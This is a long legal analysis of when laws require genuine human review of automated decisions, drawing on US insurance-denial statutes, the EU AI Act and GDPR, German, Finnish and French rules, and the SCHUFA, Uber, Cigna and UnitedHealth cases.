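| Arizona HB 2175 | 1 July 2026 | Deny a claim or prior authorization for lack of medical necessity |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | Deny, delay or downgrade a request for lack of medical necessity |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | Issue an adverse determination |
| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | Make an adverse preauthorization decision on clinical grounds |

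All of these laws leave room for software to approve requests. Iowa, for example, allows an algorithm to do the initial review, and the insurer can approve a request that meets the criteria without anyone reading it. If the request doesn't meet the criteria, only a qualified reviewer or a clinical peer (a clinician with relevant expertise) can deny or downgrade it, and the insurer must explain the reasons in writing.

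Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a month and its software approves 7,500 of them. Clinicians read the other 2,500, approve 1,500 and deny 1,000. The software makes the final decision on three quarters of the requests, but a clinician still makes every denial. At ten minutes a request, the clinicians spend about 420 hours a month, compared with almost 1,700 if they had to read every request.

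An insurer following such a rule has to be careful about what counts as an approval. If a doctor requests twelve sessions of physiotherapy and the software approves six, it has modified the request under California's law and downgraded it under Iowa's, so a clinician would have to make that decision too. Delay is harder to define. Software that passes a request to a clinician has not refused it, but the patient may wait a week for an answer she would otherwise have had in seconds. The laws presumably allow an ordinary wait for review, since they require the review, but an insurer that let the queue grow to discourage claims would find the delay harder to defend.

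The states also differ in how specifically they describe the clinician's work. Washington lists what the reviewer must evaluate, much as California does, and requires insurers to report each year the percentage of their denials made with the help of AI. Georgia's act requires a clinical peer to take part in the review and bars AI systems from superseding that person's judgement. Utah and Arizona require whoever makes the denial to exercise independent medical judgement and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That wording covers a spreadsheet or a consultant's report as well as AI, so lawmakers won't have to revise it when the technology changes.

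Private insurers cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled Americans, through Medicare Advantage plans. Since the 2024 coverage year, a plan that expects to refuse all or part of a request for lack of medical necessity must first have a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise review it (42 CFR 422.566(d)). The plan must also base medical necessity on the individual's history, physician recommendations and clinical notes (42 CFR 422.101(c)). The agency that runs Medicare explained in February 2024 that a plan may, for example, use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but can't end her coverage based on that prediction alone.

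State laws don't cover everyone with private insurance. Most Americans insured through an employer belong to self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself, and a federal law called ERISA largely prevents states from regulating those plans. The state laws also mostly don't apply to denials that aren't based on medical necessity, such as those for a lapsed policy or a missing form.

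There is a reasonable case for treating denials differently from approvals. An insurer saves money by refusing care, at least in the short run, and the patient bears most of the harm if the refusal is wrong. Requiring a clinician to decide makes each denial slower and more expensive, which offsets some of the insurer's incentive to refuse. But the added expense may be trivial if the clinician spends only a few seconds on each case. Automatically approving an unnecessary operation can also harm the patient, and the laws rely on the doctor who requested it to have checked that it was needed.

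### Oversight built into the system

The EU AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and visa applications. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
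- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

Article 26 also requires an organisation using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

None of this requires a person to approve each decision. A benefit agency could let a high-risk system decide thousands of claims a day while two trained officials monitored its results and had the power to reverse them. Article 14 also does not entitle a claimant to have one of those officials review her case. She would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR or the ordinary appeals system for that. The list of abilities also relies heavily on awareness of automation bias, although telling people about this bias has not reliably protected them from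 it.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which tries to recognise people from a distance by comparing, for example, faces on a camera with a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover checks that someone is who she claims to be, such as comparing a traveller's face with her passport. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, so it may not apply in some of the settings where a false match does the most harm.

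A second reviewer helps less if both people make the same mistakes. Suppose 5% of false matches look enough like the wanted person to fool everybody, and each reviewer independently confirms 5% of the rest. One reviewer would confirm 9.75% of all false matches (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05). If the two reviewers' mistakes were entirely unrelated, both would confirm the same false match less than 1% of the time. Because the lookalikes fool them both, they both confirm 5.2% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05²). The second reviewer still cuts false confirmations almost in half. Giving one of them different information, such as the wanted person's height or known whereabouts, would reduce false confirmations further.

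Article 14 was due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from August 2026. The EU has postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. It did this through the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, adopted on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The other part, which would change the GDPR, is still under negotiation.

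### Limits on the decision and the software

Germany restricts full automation mainly by the kind of decision. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a specific legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion and no margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to fine a shop or warn it. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether the conditions themselves are met, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post. Registering a car involves neither if the documents are in order, and Germany allows software to do it.

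German tax offices and social security agencies have separate provisions, also from 2017. A tax office may assess a return entirely by software unless there is a reason for an official to handle it (section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code). One such reason is that the taxpayer has written something in the return's designated free-text field. Taxpayers with unusual circumstances can therefore get a person to read the return before the decision, without appealing afterwards. The Code also requires tax offices that use automated risk checks to send a random selection of returns to officials for full examination.

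Social security agencies must similarly consider facts a claimant has supplied that the automated process would otherwise miss. Australia's Robodebt scheme had nothing like the free-text rule.

Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act on 1 May 2023. An authority may automate a matter only if it needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The software must follow rules that people have written in advance from the applicable law, which excludes learned systems from making the final decision. The authority must state in the decision that it was automated. The person concerned must be able to challenge the decision free of charge, unless the authority granted what they asked for.

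France reached a partly similar position through its Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld a law that let agencies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, citing the law's safeguards. The agency has to disclose that it used an algorithm and explain its main features on request. It can't use sensitive data. If the person appeals within the agency, the agency can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The EU's Digital Services Act also places this restriction on online platforms handling complaints.

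The Council added that the agency must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to the person. An agency therefore can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

The French decision leaves room for machine learning in government, although people sometimes describe it as a ban. Most learned models stop changing after training, and an agency could validate each new version before using it. The requirement for a detailed, intelligible explanation is harder to meet. A small model that adds up points for ten known factors might meet it, while a large neural network probably wouldn't.

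Excluding learned systems doesn't ensure correct decisions, as the rule-based Robodebt and MiDAS systems showed. MiDAS would probably have failed the Finnish test anyway, because fraud depends on what the individual claimant intended. Robodebt's income averaging looks more like routine arithmetic. A Finnish authority would still have had to reject it because it didn't follow the law on fortnightly income, but noticing that depends on somebody checking the rule before the software applies it.

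### An insurance denial and a visa approval

Suppose a woman's doctor asks her health insurer to approve back surgery. The insurer's software finds no record of the physiotherapy that patients are expected to try first, so it classifies the operation as not medically necessary. She did have the physiotherapy, but at a clinic whose records the insurer can't see. Suppose also that a man applies for a two-week visitor's visa, and the software finds complete documents and no warnings against him. Does the law allow the software to refuse the surgery and grant the visa without a person checking?

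| Legal requirement | Refusing the surgery | Granting the visa |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on solely automated decisions (GDPR Article 22) | Only with explicit consent or under a suitable law | In practice, only if a law authorises it |
| Denials reserved for a clinician (US health insurance laws) | No | Outside these laws, but the same principle would allow it |
| Human oversight by design (EU AI Act) | Yes, if people can oversee and override the system | Yes, on the same condition |
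| Limits on the decision or software (Germany, Finland, France) | Probably not, if the insurer is a public body | Probably not, if an official has to judge his intentions |

Under the GDPR, the insurer has to meet the stricter condition for health data. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers use software to grant a claim in full, or to apply a binding fee schedule and refuse part of a bill if the customer can ask for human intervention. It doesn't cover judgements about medical necessity. If the woman had explicitly consented to automated decisions, the refusal could take effect at once, and she would have to ask for a person to review it before she could explain about the physiotherapy.

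In Washington State, a clinician would have to consider her history and her doctor's recommendation before the insurer could refuse. That would give her a better chance, particularly if the doctor's letter mentions the physiotherapy. If it doesn't, and the clinician has only the insurer's records, he may well agree with the software.

The AI Act might not cover her case. Its high-risk list includes assessing risk and setting prices in health insurance, but doesn't clearly include deciding claims. The Act is more likely to cover a public insurer, because the list separately includes public benefits and healthcare services. Even then, the Act would only require that the insurer's staff be able to override the refusal.

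A public insurer would find it harder to comply with the Finnish rule, because medical necessity calls for individual consideration, and with the French rule, because it excludes health data. The Finnish rule would be much easier to satisfy if the software had refused her because her coverage had expired last year, since software can check an expiry date.

In the visa case, the decision favours the applicant. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, since it covers legal effects of any kind, but its right to human intervention achieves nothing because the man has his visa and no reason to complain. If the approval was a mistake, any harm falls on other people, and only the AI Act's oversight requirement gives an official the means to notice a run of bad approvals and stop the system.

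The EU already has a law for a similar case. Its 2018 regulation covers ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa. The system issues an authorisation automatically if its checks against databases and risk rules find no hits. Staff manually process any application with a hit, and only a national authority can refuse an authorisation. The system can therefore approve but not refuse, which is the same one-sided authority that US insurers have over medical care.

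Ordinary visa decisions are harder to automate because an official has to assess whether the applicant intends to leave before the visa expires. German consulates fall outside the Administrative Procedure Act, but if the Act's test applied to them, the need for that assessment would rule out full automation, as would the Finnish rule. This would be true even if the software would approve the application, or predicted departures better than the official did.

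## What counts as human review in law

A doctor at a health insurer has 300 denials to get through in an eight-hour day. Software has marked each request as not medically necessary, and each denial takes effect when she confirms it. She confirms all 300, which allows an average of 96 seconds for each without breaks. Under both the laws that reserve denials for a clinician and the laws that restrict solely automated decisions, the question is whether she reviewed those cases.

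Regulators and courts look at whether the reviewer had the authority to change the outcome, was competent to judge it, could see the evidence and had time to read it. They also ask whether the reviewer actually considered the case and whether anyone can prove it. None of the main legal standards sets a minimum review time. European regulators took this approach in the guidelines they first adopted in 2017 on Article 22 of the GDPR. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that, under those guidelines, a decision is still automated if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score.

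### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and banks use these scores to decide on loans. One applicant who had been refused by a bank asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

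The EU's Court of Justice rejected that last argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. The Court also saw a gap in SCHUFA's reading of the law. Applicants could be left without an explanation of their score, because the bank had not calculated it and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision it had to explain.

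A score is therefore itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. The Court sent the case back to the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring.

After SCHUFA, a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having one firm calculate the answer and another firm's employee sign it. If an outside vendor's software produced the 300 recommendations, the vendor may be making automated decisions as well. The Court set no percentage for "draws strongly", and a high rate of agreement with the software does not prove strong reliance on its own, because a careful reviewer may also agree with it often.

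### Uber: a review that the company could not prove

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with a reviewer's work more directly. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them or hearing their side, which cost them substantial income. When the drivers asked for the data and reasoning behind the decisions, Uber replied that its Risk team in Krakow had manually investigated each case after a fraud signal, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the case.

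A lower court had accepted that the team's work counted as human involvement. On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal overturned that finding because Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by Fountain Court Chambers). Uber's evidence did not establish what the team did in each case. It also included no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and whose cases it had then decided based on the conversation.

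Three of the four drivers won on their requests for information, and the court found too little to support the fourth, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. The case was about access to information, so the court did not decide whether anybody had committed fraud. In October 2023 a district court found that Uber had still not complied in two drivers' cases and imposed €584,000 in penalties, as ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports. (ADCU is the union that backed the drivers.)

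In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary blocks for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint from more than 170 drivers. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber maintains its policies include human reviews. The company has appealed, and no court had issued a final ruling by October, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

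### Four written standards

Both courts were interpreting a regulation that hardly describes human review. Newer texts are more specific, though several are not yet final or in force.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on 31 March 2026, including the relevant chapter, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026). The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). As of August, the final guidance had not been published, and a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, was not expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The final wording may therefore differ from the draft.

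California has two sets of rules. Its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology cover significant decisions in employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare. SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, covers only decisions to discipline or dismiss workers. Colorado's SB 26-189 covers a wider range of decisions, including insurance and public benefits. Colorado's Department of Law proposed detailed rules under that law on 11 August 2026.

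| Standard | When the person acts | What the person must do | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK draft guidance | Before the decision applies, in every case | Assess the case, with power to alter the result | Final version awaited in August 2026 |
| California regulations | While making the decision | Evaluate the output and other relevant information | Compliance from 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Before the employer acts on the output | Corroborate it | In force from 1 July 2027 |
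| Colorado SB 26-189 | After an adverse decision, on request | Reconsider the evidence without defaulting to the output | In force from 1 January 2027, with rules still only proposed in November 2026 |

Under the UK draft and California's regulations, human involvement determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply. An organisation can avoid those duties by showing that it has a real reviewer, which gives it a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do. The ICO dealt with more than 30 employers for a report on recruitment. Many described their tools as decision support, but the evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

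Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on a system's output to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on the output, a person must corroborate the decision using the data behind it or other relevant information, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The National Law Review points out that the act does not define "primarily relies". But once someone shows that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules.

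"Corroborate" is an odd word for a review, because it means looking for support. A manager told to corroborate a dismissal may stop at the first document that fits. But the requirement favours the employee when there is doubt, because an output that nobody can support is unusable. Most review procedures instead let the output stand unless the reviewer finds a reason to reject it.

Colorado's right to review applies when a system "materially influenced" an adverse decision, even if a person made it. The proposed rules would require, whenever feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision and is not the decision-maker's subordinate. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the company would have to reply within 45 days and, where possible, suspend the decision in the meantime.

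### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

Colorado companies have to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The proposed rules narrow that phrase, which on its own could excuse almost any company that finds review expensive. The company must prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. The factors include the harm to the person and whether it is reversible, the value of looking at the available evidence, the cost of the review and the company's size.

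Suppose a large employer's software helps to reject 20,000 applicants in a year, and 5% of them ask for a review. At 30 minutes each, the 1,000 reviews would take 500 hours, about a quarter of one employee's working year. A large employer could hardly call that workload unreasonable. A ten-person firm with the same number of applications might have a better case for calling it unreasonable, although its size would be only one factor.

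The rules presume that review is reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need. The company can rebut this by showing that review is technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome. The claim that review could not change the outcome is easy to accept if a patient's insurance had expired, since no medical record would alter the date. The claim is much weaker for the patient whose insurer can't see her physiotherapy records, because the insurer would sincerely believe that review could change nothing, and only a review would show that it was wrong.

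Colorado's law remains valid, but according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a court order of 27 April 2026 temporarily bars the state's attorney general from enforcing it while a challenge backed by the federal government continues. The bar lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a request for an injunction, and it also protects companies from later action over violations in that period.

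### The elements of a real review

The UK draft, California's regulations and Colorado's law all require the reviewer to have authority to change the outcome. Colorado's proposed rules would also bar senior management from steering the reviewer and require that she be protected from retaliation. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft Dutch guidance from 2025 that requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system and to use it.

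The insurer's doctor may have an override button and still lack authority, for example if a manager restores the denial each time she overrides it, or if her bonus depends on how often she agrees with the system. Requiring a supervisor's sign-off doesn't always take away a reviewer's authority. The Allegheny call workers needed sign-off to depart from a score, and they still departed from wrong ones.

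Competence means understanding both the subject and the software. The ICO expects reviewers to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Colorado's proposed rules also require knowledge of the subject in proportion to the potential harm, and US insurance laws often require a clinician with relevant expertise. An experienced spinal surgeon could fail the ICO's test if she did not know that the software treats a missing physiotherapy record as proof that the patient had no physiotherapy. A technician who knew this but could not judge whether the patient needed the operation would fail Colorado's test.

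The standards differ most on access to evidence. The ICO's draft asks the reviewer to consider the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". For the back-surgery patient, those data contain the gap that caused the error, so a conscientious reviewer could consider all of them and still confirm the wrong result. California's regulations also require the reviewer to consider other relevant information. Colorado requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence that is available, and its proposed rules would require reviewers to be trained to recognise when more of it is worth examining.

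SB 947 is less demanding on this point, because it lets the employer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. Suppose attendance software marks a warehouse worker absent on three days because his badge was broken. A manager who checks the badge log will find the same three absences and may think she has corroborated them. His supervisor's account, or sales records with his initials, would show that he was at work.

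The texts address time least directly. Colorado's 45 days is a deadline for the company and does not guarantee the reviewer a minimum amount of time. The ICO says the review must take place before the decision applies to the person, while the reviewer can still change it. If a reviewer has the full file but only seconds to look at it, her review does not count because she cannot have considered the evidence.

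Actual consideration means the reviewer forms a view of the individual case. The ICO expects the reviewer to be actively involved and to apply its criteria to every decision. Spot checks are insufficient because they miss some cases. By that standard, a clinic that samples 10% of its software's renewals after they take effect has no meaningful human involvement in any of them, because nobody reads the other 90% and the sampled ones are read too late. Designing the software or entering its data doesn't count as meaningful involvement either. Colorado's law forbids the reviewer to default to the system's output. A doctor who selects fifty denials and confirms them with one click meets neither the ICO's requirement nor Colorado's.

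Finally, the organisation has to keep a record of the review. The ICO asks organisations to record how a person was involved. Colorado's proposed rules list what the record should contain: the reviewer's identity, authority and training, timestamps, the evidence available to her, the information she had about the system, her decision and a written justification. The reasons sent to the affected person must refer to the evidence in the case and can't just repeat the tool's general logic. A log with "reviewed, criteria not met" entered 300 times would meet very few of these requirements. Uber's defence failed because it lacked evidence, and a company that reviewed its cases carefully could lose for the same reason if it wrote nothing down.

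### The suits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

In two American lawsuits, plaintiffs accuse health insurers of using doctors or other staff as a formality. Both suits followed press investigations. The rulings described so far came before any trial and concern the plaintiffs' allegations.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, March 2023) describes a Cigna system called PxDx, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for that diagnosis. When they don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor to sign the denial. According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

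In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, patients allege that their health plans promised a decision by a medical director and that Cigna let the algorithm decide instead. Cigna disputes this, describing PxDx as a simple sorting tool that uses no AI and speeds up payment. It also points out that the review takes place after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from receiving care. A patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed, finding it plausible that Cigna had departed from the plans' terms.

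*Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for the care of patients in its Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need.

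The complaint also alleges a 90% error rate, which people often repeat as fact. The figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The figures don't show how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but sick patients may also give up on strong cases.

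In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty to act in good faith survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, and a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without having to create new rules for Medicare.

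Neither ruling found that the insurer had done what the plaintiffs allege. Either suit may have progressed or settled after early 2025, so it is worth checking the dockets before relying on them. Both suits depend heavily on the wording of the insurers' documents. Even a victory for the patients might establish only that an insurer must provide the doctor it promised, and leave open how careful that doctor's review must be.

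### 300 denials in a day

The doctor who spends 96 seconds on each case takes 80 times as long as the average ProPublica reported, so her position is less clear-cut. Suppose she is qualified and free to override the software. Her screen shows the software's one-paragraph summary, and she can open the full file with one click. Suppose also that each standard covered her work, although SB 947 applies only to employment.

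| Standard | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| UK draft guidance | Fails if she reads only the summaries | Evidence that she assessed each case |
| California regulations | Fails if she ignores relevant information in the files | Files that contain nothing else relevant |
| California SB 947 | Fails for each denial she did not corroborate | A quick check that supports the output |
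| Colorado SB 26-189 | Her confirmation is not the review the law requires | A separate review for each patient who asks |

Whether she can properly review all 300 denials depends heavily on what kind they are. If 240 are duplicate requests or operations that the insurer has already approved, she might check each properly in 30 seconds. That takes two hours and leaves six hours for the other 60 cases, or six minutes each, in which a quick reviewer could properly consider some medical questions. If all 300 involve a judgement about surgery, she almost certainly can't give each one proper consideration.

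SB 947 is probably the easiest of the four to satisfy at this speed, because matching an output to its own data is quick. Colorado's is the hardest, because even after a careful first decision, the patient is entitled to a review by someone else. But patients have to ask for that review, and if 5% did, the insurer would have to provide only 15 for that day's decisions.

SCHUFA adds a risk for the insurer even if the doctor's authority is undisputed. If she draws strongly on the software's recommendation because she has no time to depart from it, the recommendation may count as the decision under European law. Hiring a better-qualified doctor would not help unless she also had that time.

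### Override rates and minutes per case

An override rate of zero does not by itself prove that human review was inadequate. If 1% of the software's denials are wrong, there is still about a 5% chance that a batch of 300 contains no errors (0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 74%, so even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to override in most batches.

A longer period is more informative. Over 20 working days she confirms 6,000 denials. If the software's error rate is 1%, about 60 of them are wrong, and a reviewer who caught only 30% of those errors would correctly override about 18 denials. If she overrode none, something is wrong with the review, though she may be attentive and lack the evidence she needs. This argument also requires an independent estimate of the software's error rate, which the insurer may not have and the patients' lawyers almost certainly don't.

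A healthy-looking override rate proves even less. An insurer worried about a lawsuit could tell its doctors to overturn 5% of denials, and this doctor could meet the target by approving the 15 cheapest requests each day. The Dutch expectation that reviewers use their authority is a sensible warning against reviewers who never disagree, but it would work badly as a quota.

Time per case is better evidence that a review was inadequate than that it was adequate. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a company with that average has to argue that reading the file was unnecessary. But a recorded time of ten minutes may mean that the doctor read the file or only that she left it open. An average also doesn't show how she divided her time among cases. If she spent one second on each of 290 cases and 45 minutes on each of the other ten, her average would be 91 seconds.

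Organisations' own reports are even weaker evidence. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of businesses using AI said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% reported no oversight. The survey doesn't directly contradict the ICO's recruitment findings, because it covers many uses of AI that involve no decision about a person. But the employers in those findings had also thought people were making the decisions.

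A court could learn more from the files of perhaps 50 randomly chosen denials. The system's log shows whether the reviewing doctor opened the treating physician's letter before confirming the denial, and her written reasons show whether she used anything in it. An independent clinician can judge whether the evidence she had supported the denial. If the letter mentions six months of physiotherapy and she refused surgery because the patient had had none, it makes little difference whether she spent 96 seconds or ten minutes on the case.

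## Whether automated review can meet a human review requirement

The insurer could replace the doctor who has 96 seconds for each denial with a second automated system, which would have time to process every page of all 300 files. In this automated review, one system would examine another's decision and no person would judge the individual case. It might well be more thorough than the review patients get now. Whether it would be lawful depends first on the wording of the rule. If the wording is ambiguous, it also depends on the purpose of the review and the second system's record of catching the first one's mistakes.

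### Rules that require a person

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a decision that passes through two systems still fits that description. Someone with a right to human intervention can therefore insist on it, however good the second system is. The US insurance laws are stricter, because only a clinician may issue a denial. Under California's privacy regulations, a business need not offer an opt-out from automated decisions if it offers a human appeal. According to Mondaq, whoever handles the appeal must review the output, know how to use it and have authority to change the decision, so an appeal to another automated system would not be enough.

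A second system can still do much of the work under these rules. It could move the denials most likely to be wrong to the top of the doctor's queue, find the letter that mentions physiotherapy, and request the missing records from the clinic. Where the law restricts only denials, the system could also approve the surgery. Under Article 22, that approval would be another automated decision, so the insurer would need an exception that covers it. Under either kind of law, the system could not replace the required human by confirming the refusal.

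If the second system screens the 300 denials by marking 200 as clearly correct, and the doctor reads only the other 100, software alone has decided the 200. Sorting the queue instead avoids this problem as long as the doctor reads every denial.

Having software draft the decision for a person to sign is riskier. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan for unemployment benefit appeals in which software analyses the hearing transcript and documents, then recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs the ruling. The state hoped to cut the process from three hours to five minutes.

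A Nevada referee who disagrees with a ruling revises it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could reveal faults in the software, but they also give a busy referee a reason to agree. Five minutes is also too short to read most hearing transcripts. The software might well have de facto authority, even though the referee would have formal authority.

Where a rule requires human review, an organisation that wants software to do the whole task needs lawmakers to change the rule or a regulator to waive it, as Utah did for prescription renewals.

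### Rules that require only a review

Some laws give people a right to a review without specifying who must do it. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions that software made alone. The version enacted in 2018 required a natural person to do the review, but an amendment removed that requirement before the law took effect. A Brazilian lender therefore has a good argument that a second system may review and uphold a loan refusal. The lender would still have to reconsider the case, because running the same software on the same data would only repeat the first decision.

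The Council of Europe's amended data protection treaty, Convention 108, protects people from significant, solely automated decisions made without "having his or her views taken into consideration". A language model can process a person's letter and produce a different result because of it. It is harder to say whether that counts as consideration, and the treaty's wording leaves this unclear.

A law may be written on the assumption that humans will make the decisions, even if it doesn't mention them. *The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) examines the US Federal Arbitration Act, which lets courts enforce the rulings of private arbitrators. The Act's drafters would have found the idea of AI issuing rulings without human involvement absurd, and Evans concludes that courts can't enforce such rulings under the Act as now written.

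In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. The court relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee that the state will use fair procedures. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reads the ruling as requiring a human judge.

The GDPR lists the right to contest a decision separately from the right to human intervention. Sarra (2020) warns against equating the two, or reducing the right to contest to a right to complain without consequences. If Sarra is right, a brief look by an employee does not give the applicant a real chance to contest the decision. A second system could handle much of the contest by checking disputed facts and testing whether correcting them changes the result, but the organisation would still have to provide a human on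 request.

### Automation under supervision

The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms use automated tools to review users' complaints, but not rely on those tools alone. Under Article 20, a user whose post is removed or whose account is suspended has a right to complain to the platform, which must reverse its decision if the complaint shows that it was unfounded. Article 20(6), reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

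Supervising a system takes less human involvement than deciding each case, so ten trained employees who test samples and can step in might plausibly supervise a system that answers 50,000 complaints a day. But the words "not solely" apply to the decisions themselves, and if nobody looked at a particular complaint, it is hard to see what the decision rested on besides automation. The platform could argue that its staff wrote the rules and corrected the system's past mistakes, but almost any organisation could claim this about its software. The safer reading is that a person must contribute something to each decision, even if it is less than a full review.

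Article 20(6) also makes no exception for decisions in the complainant's favour. That is sensible because restoring a post can disappoint the person who reported it, who also has a right to complain.

| Wording of the rule | Screen and gather evidence | Reverse in the person's favour | Uphold the adverse decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human or a licensed professional | Yes | Yes, if the law restricts only denials | No |
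| "Review" or "reconsideration" | Yes | Probably | Possibly, if the system really reconsiders the case |
| Automation under supervision | Yes | With qualified staff involved | With qualified staff involved |

### The argument over a right to a human decision

If the wording of a human review requirement is unclear, a court will probably ask what the review is for. The usual aims are to catch errors, hear the affected person's account, hold somebody accountable and show the affected person respect.

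*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. This right would supplement system-wide measures such as audits, which US proposals have mostly concentrated on. The paper compares existing schemes by how precisely the law prescribes the procedure and whether it also gives people substantive rights.

One of those schemes covers disputed credit card charges in the United States. A cardholder who disputes a charge in writing can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company has at most 90 days to finish. The deadline and the pause on payment would protect the cardholder just as well if software investigated, so a right to contest a decision doesn't have to include a right to human review.

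Huq considers the possible justifications for a right to a human decision by the state and finds none sufficient. He tests them against a case that seems to support such a right. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she failed to get federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

### Catching errors

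Huq replies that one corrected mistake doesn't show that human review reduces errors overall. Machines often make fewer errors than people, and he cites several studies in which probation officers and other professionals made predictions less accurate by overriding a risk tool.

Huq also uses the US federal sentencing guidelines as an example, since they worked like a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This example is weaker than the probation studies, because sentences can differ more without being less accurate. Huq accepts that disparities alone don't prove an arrangement is flawed.

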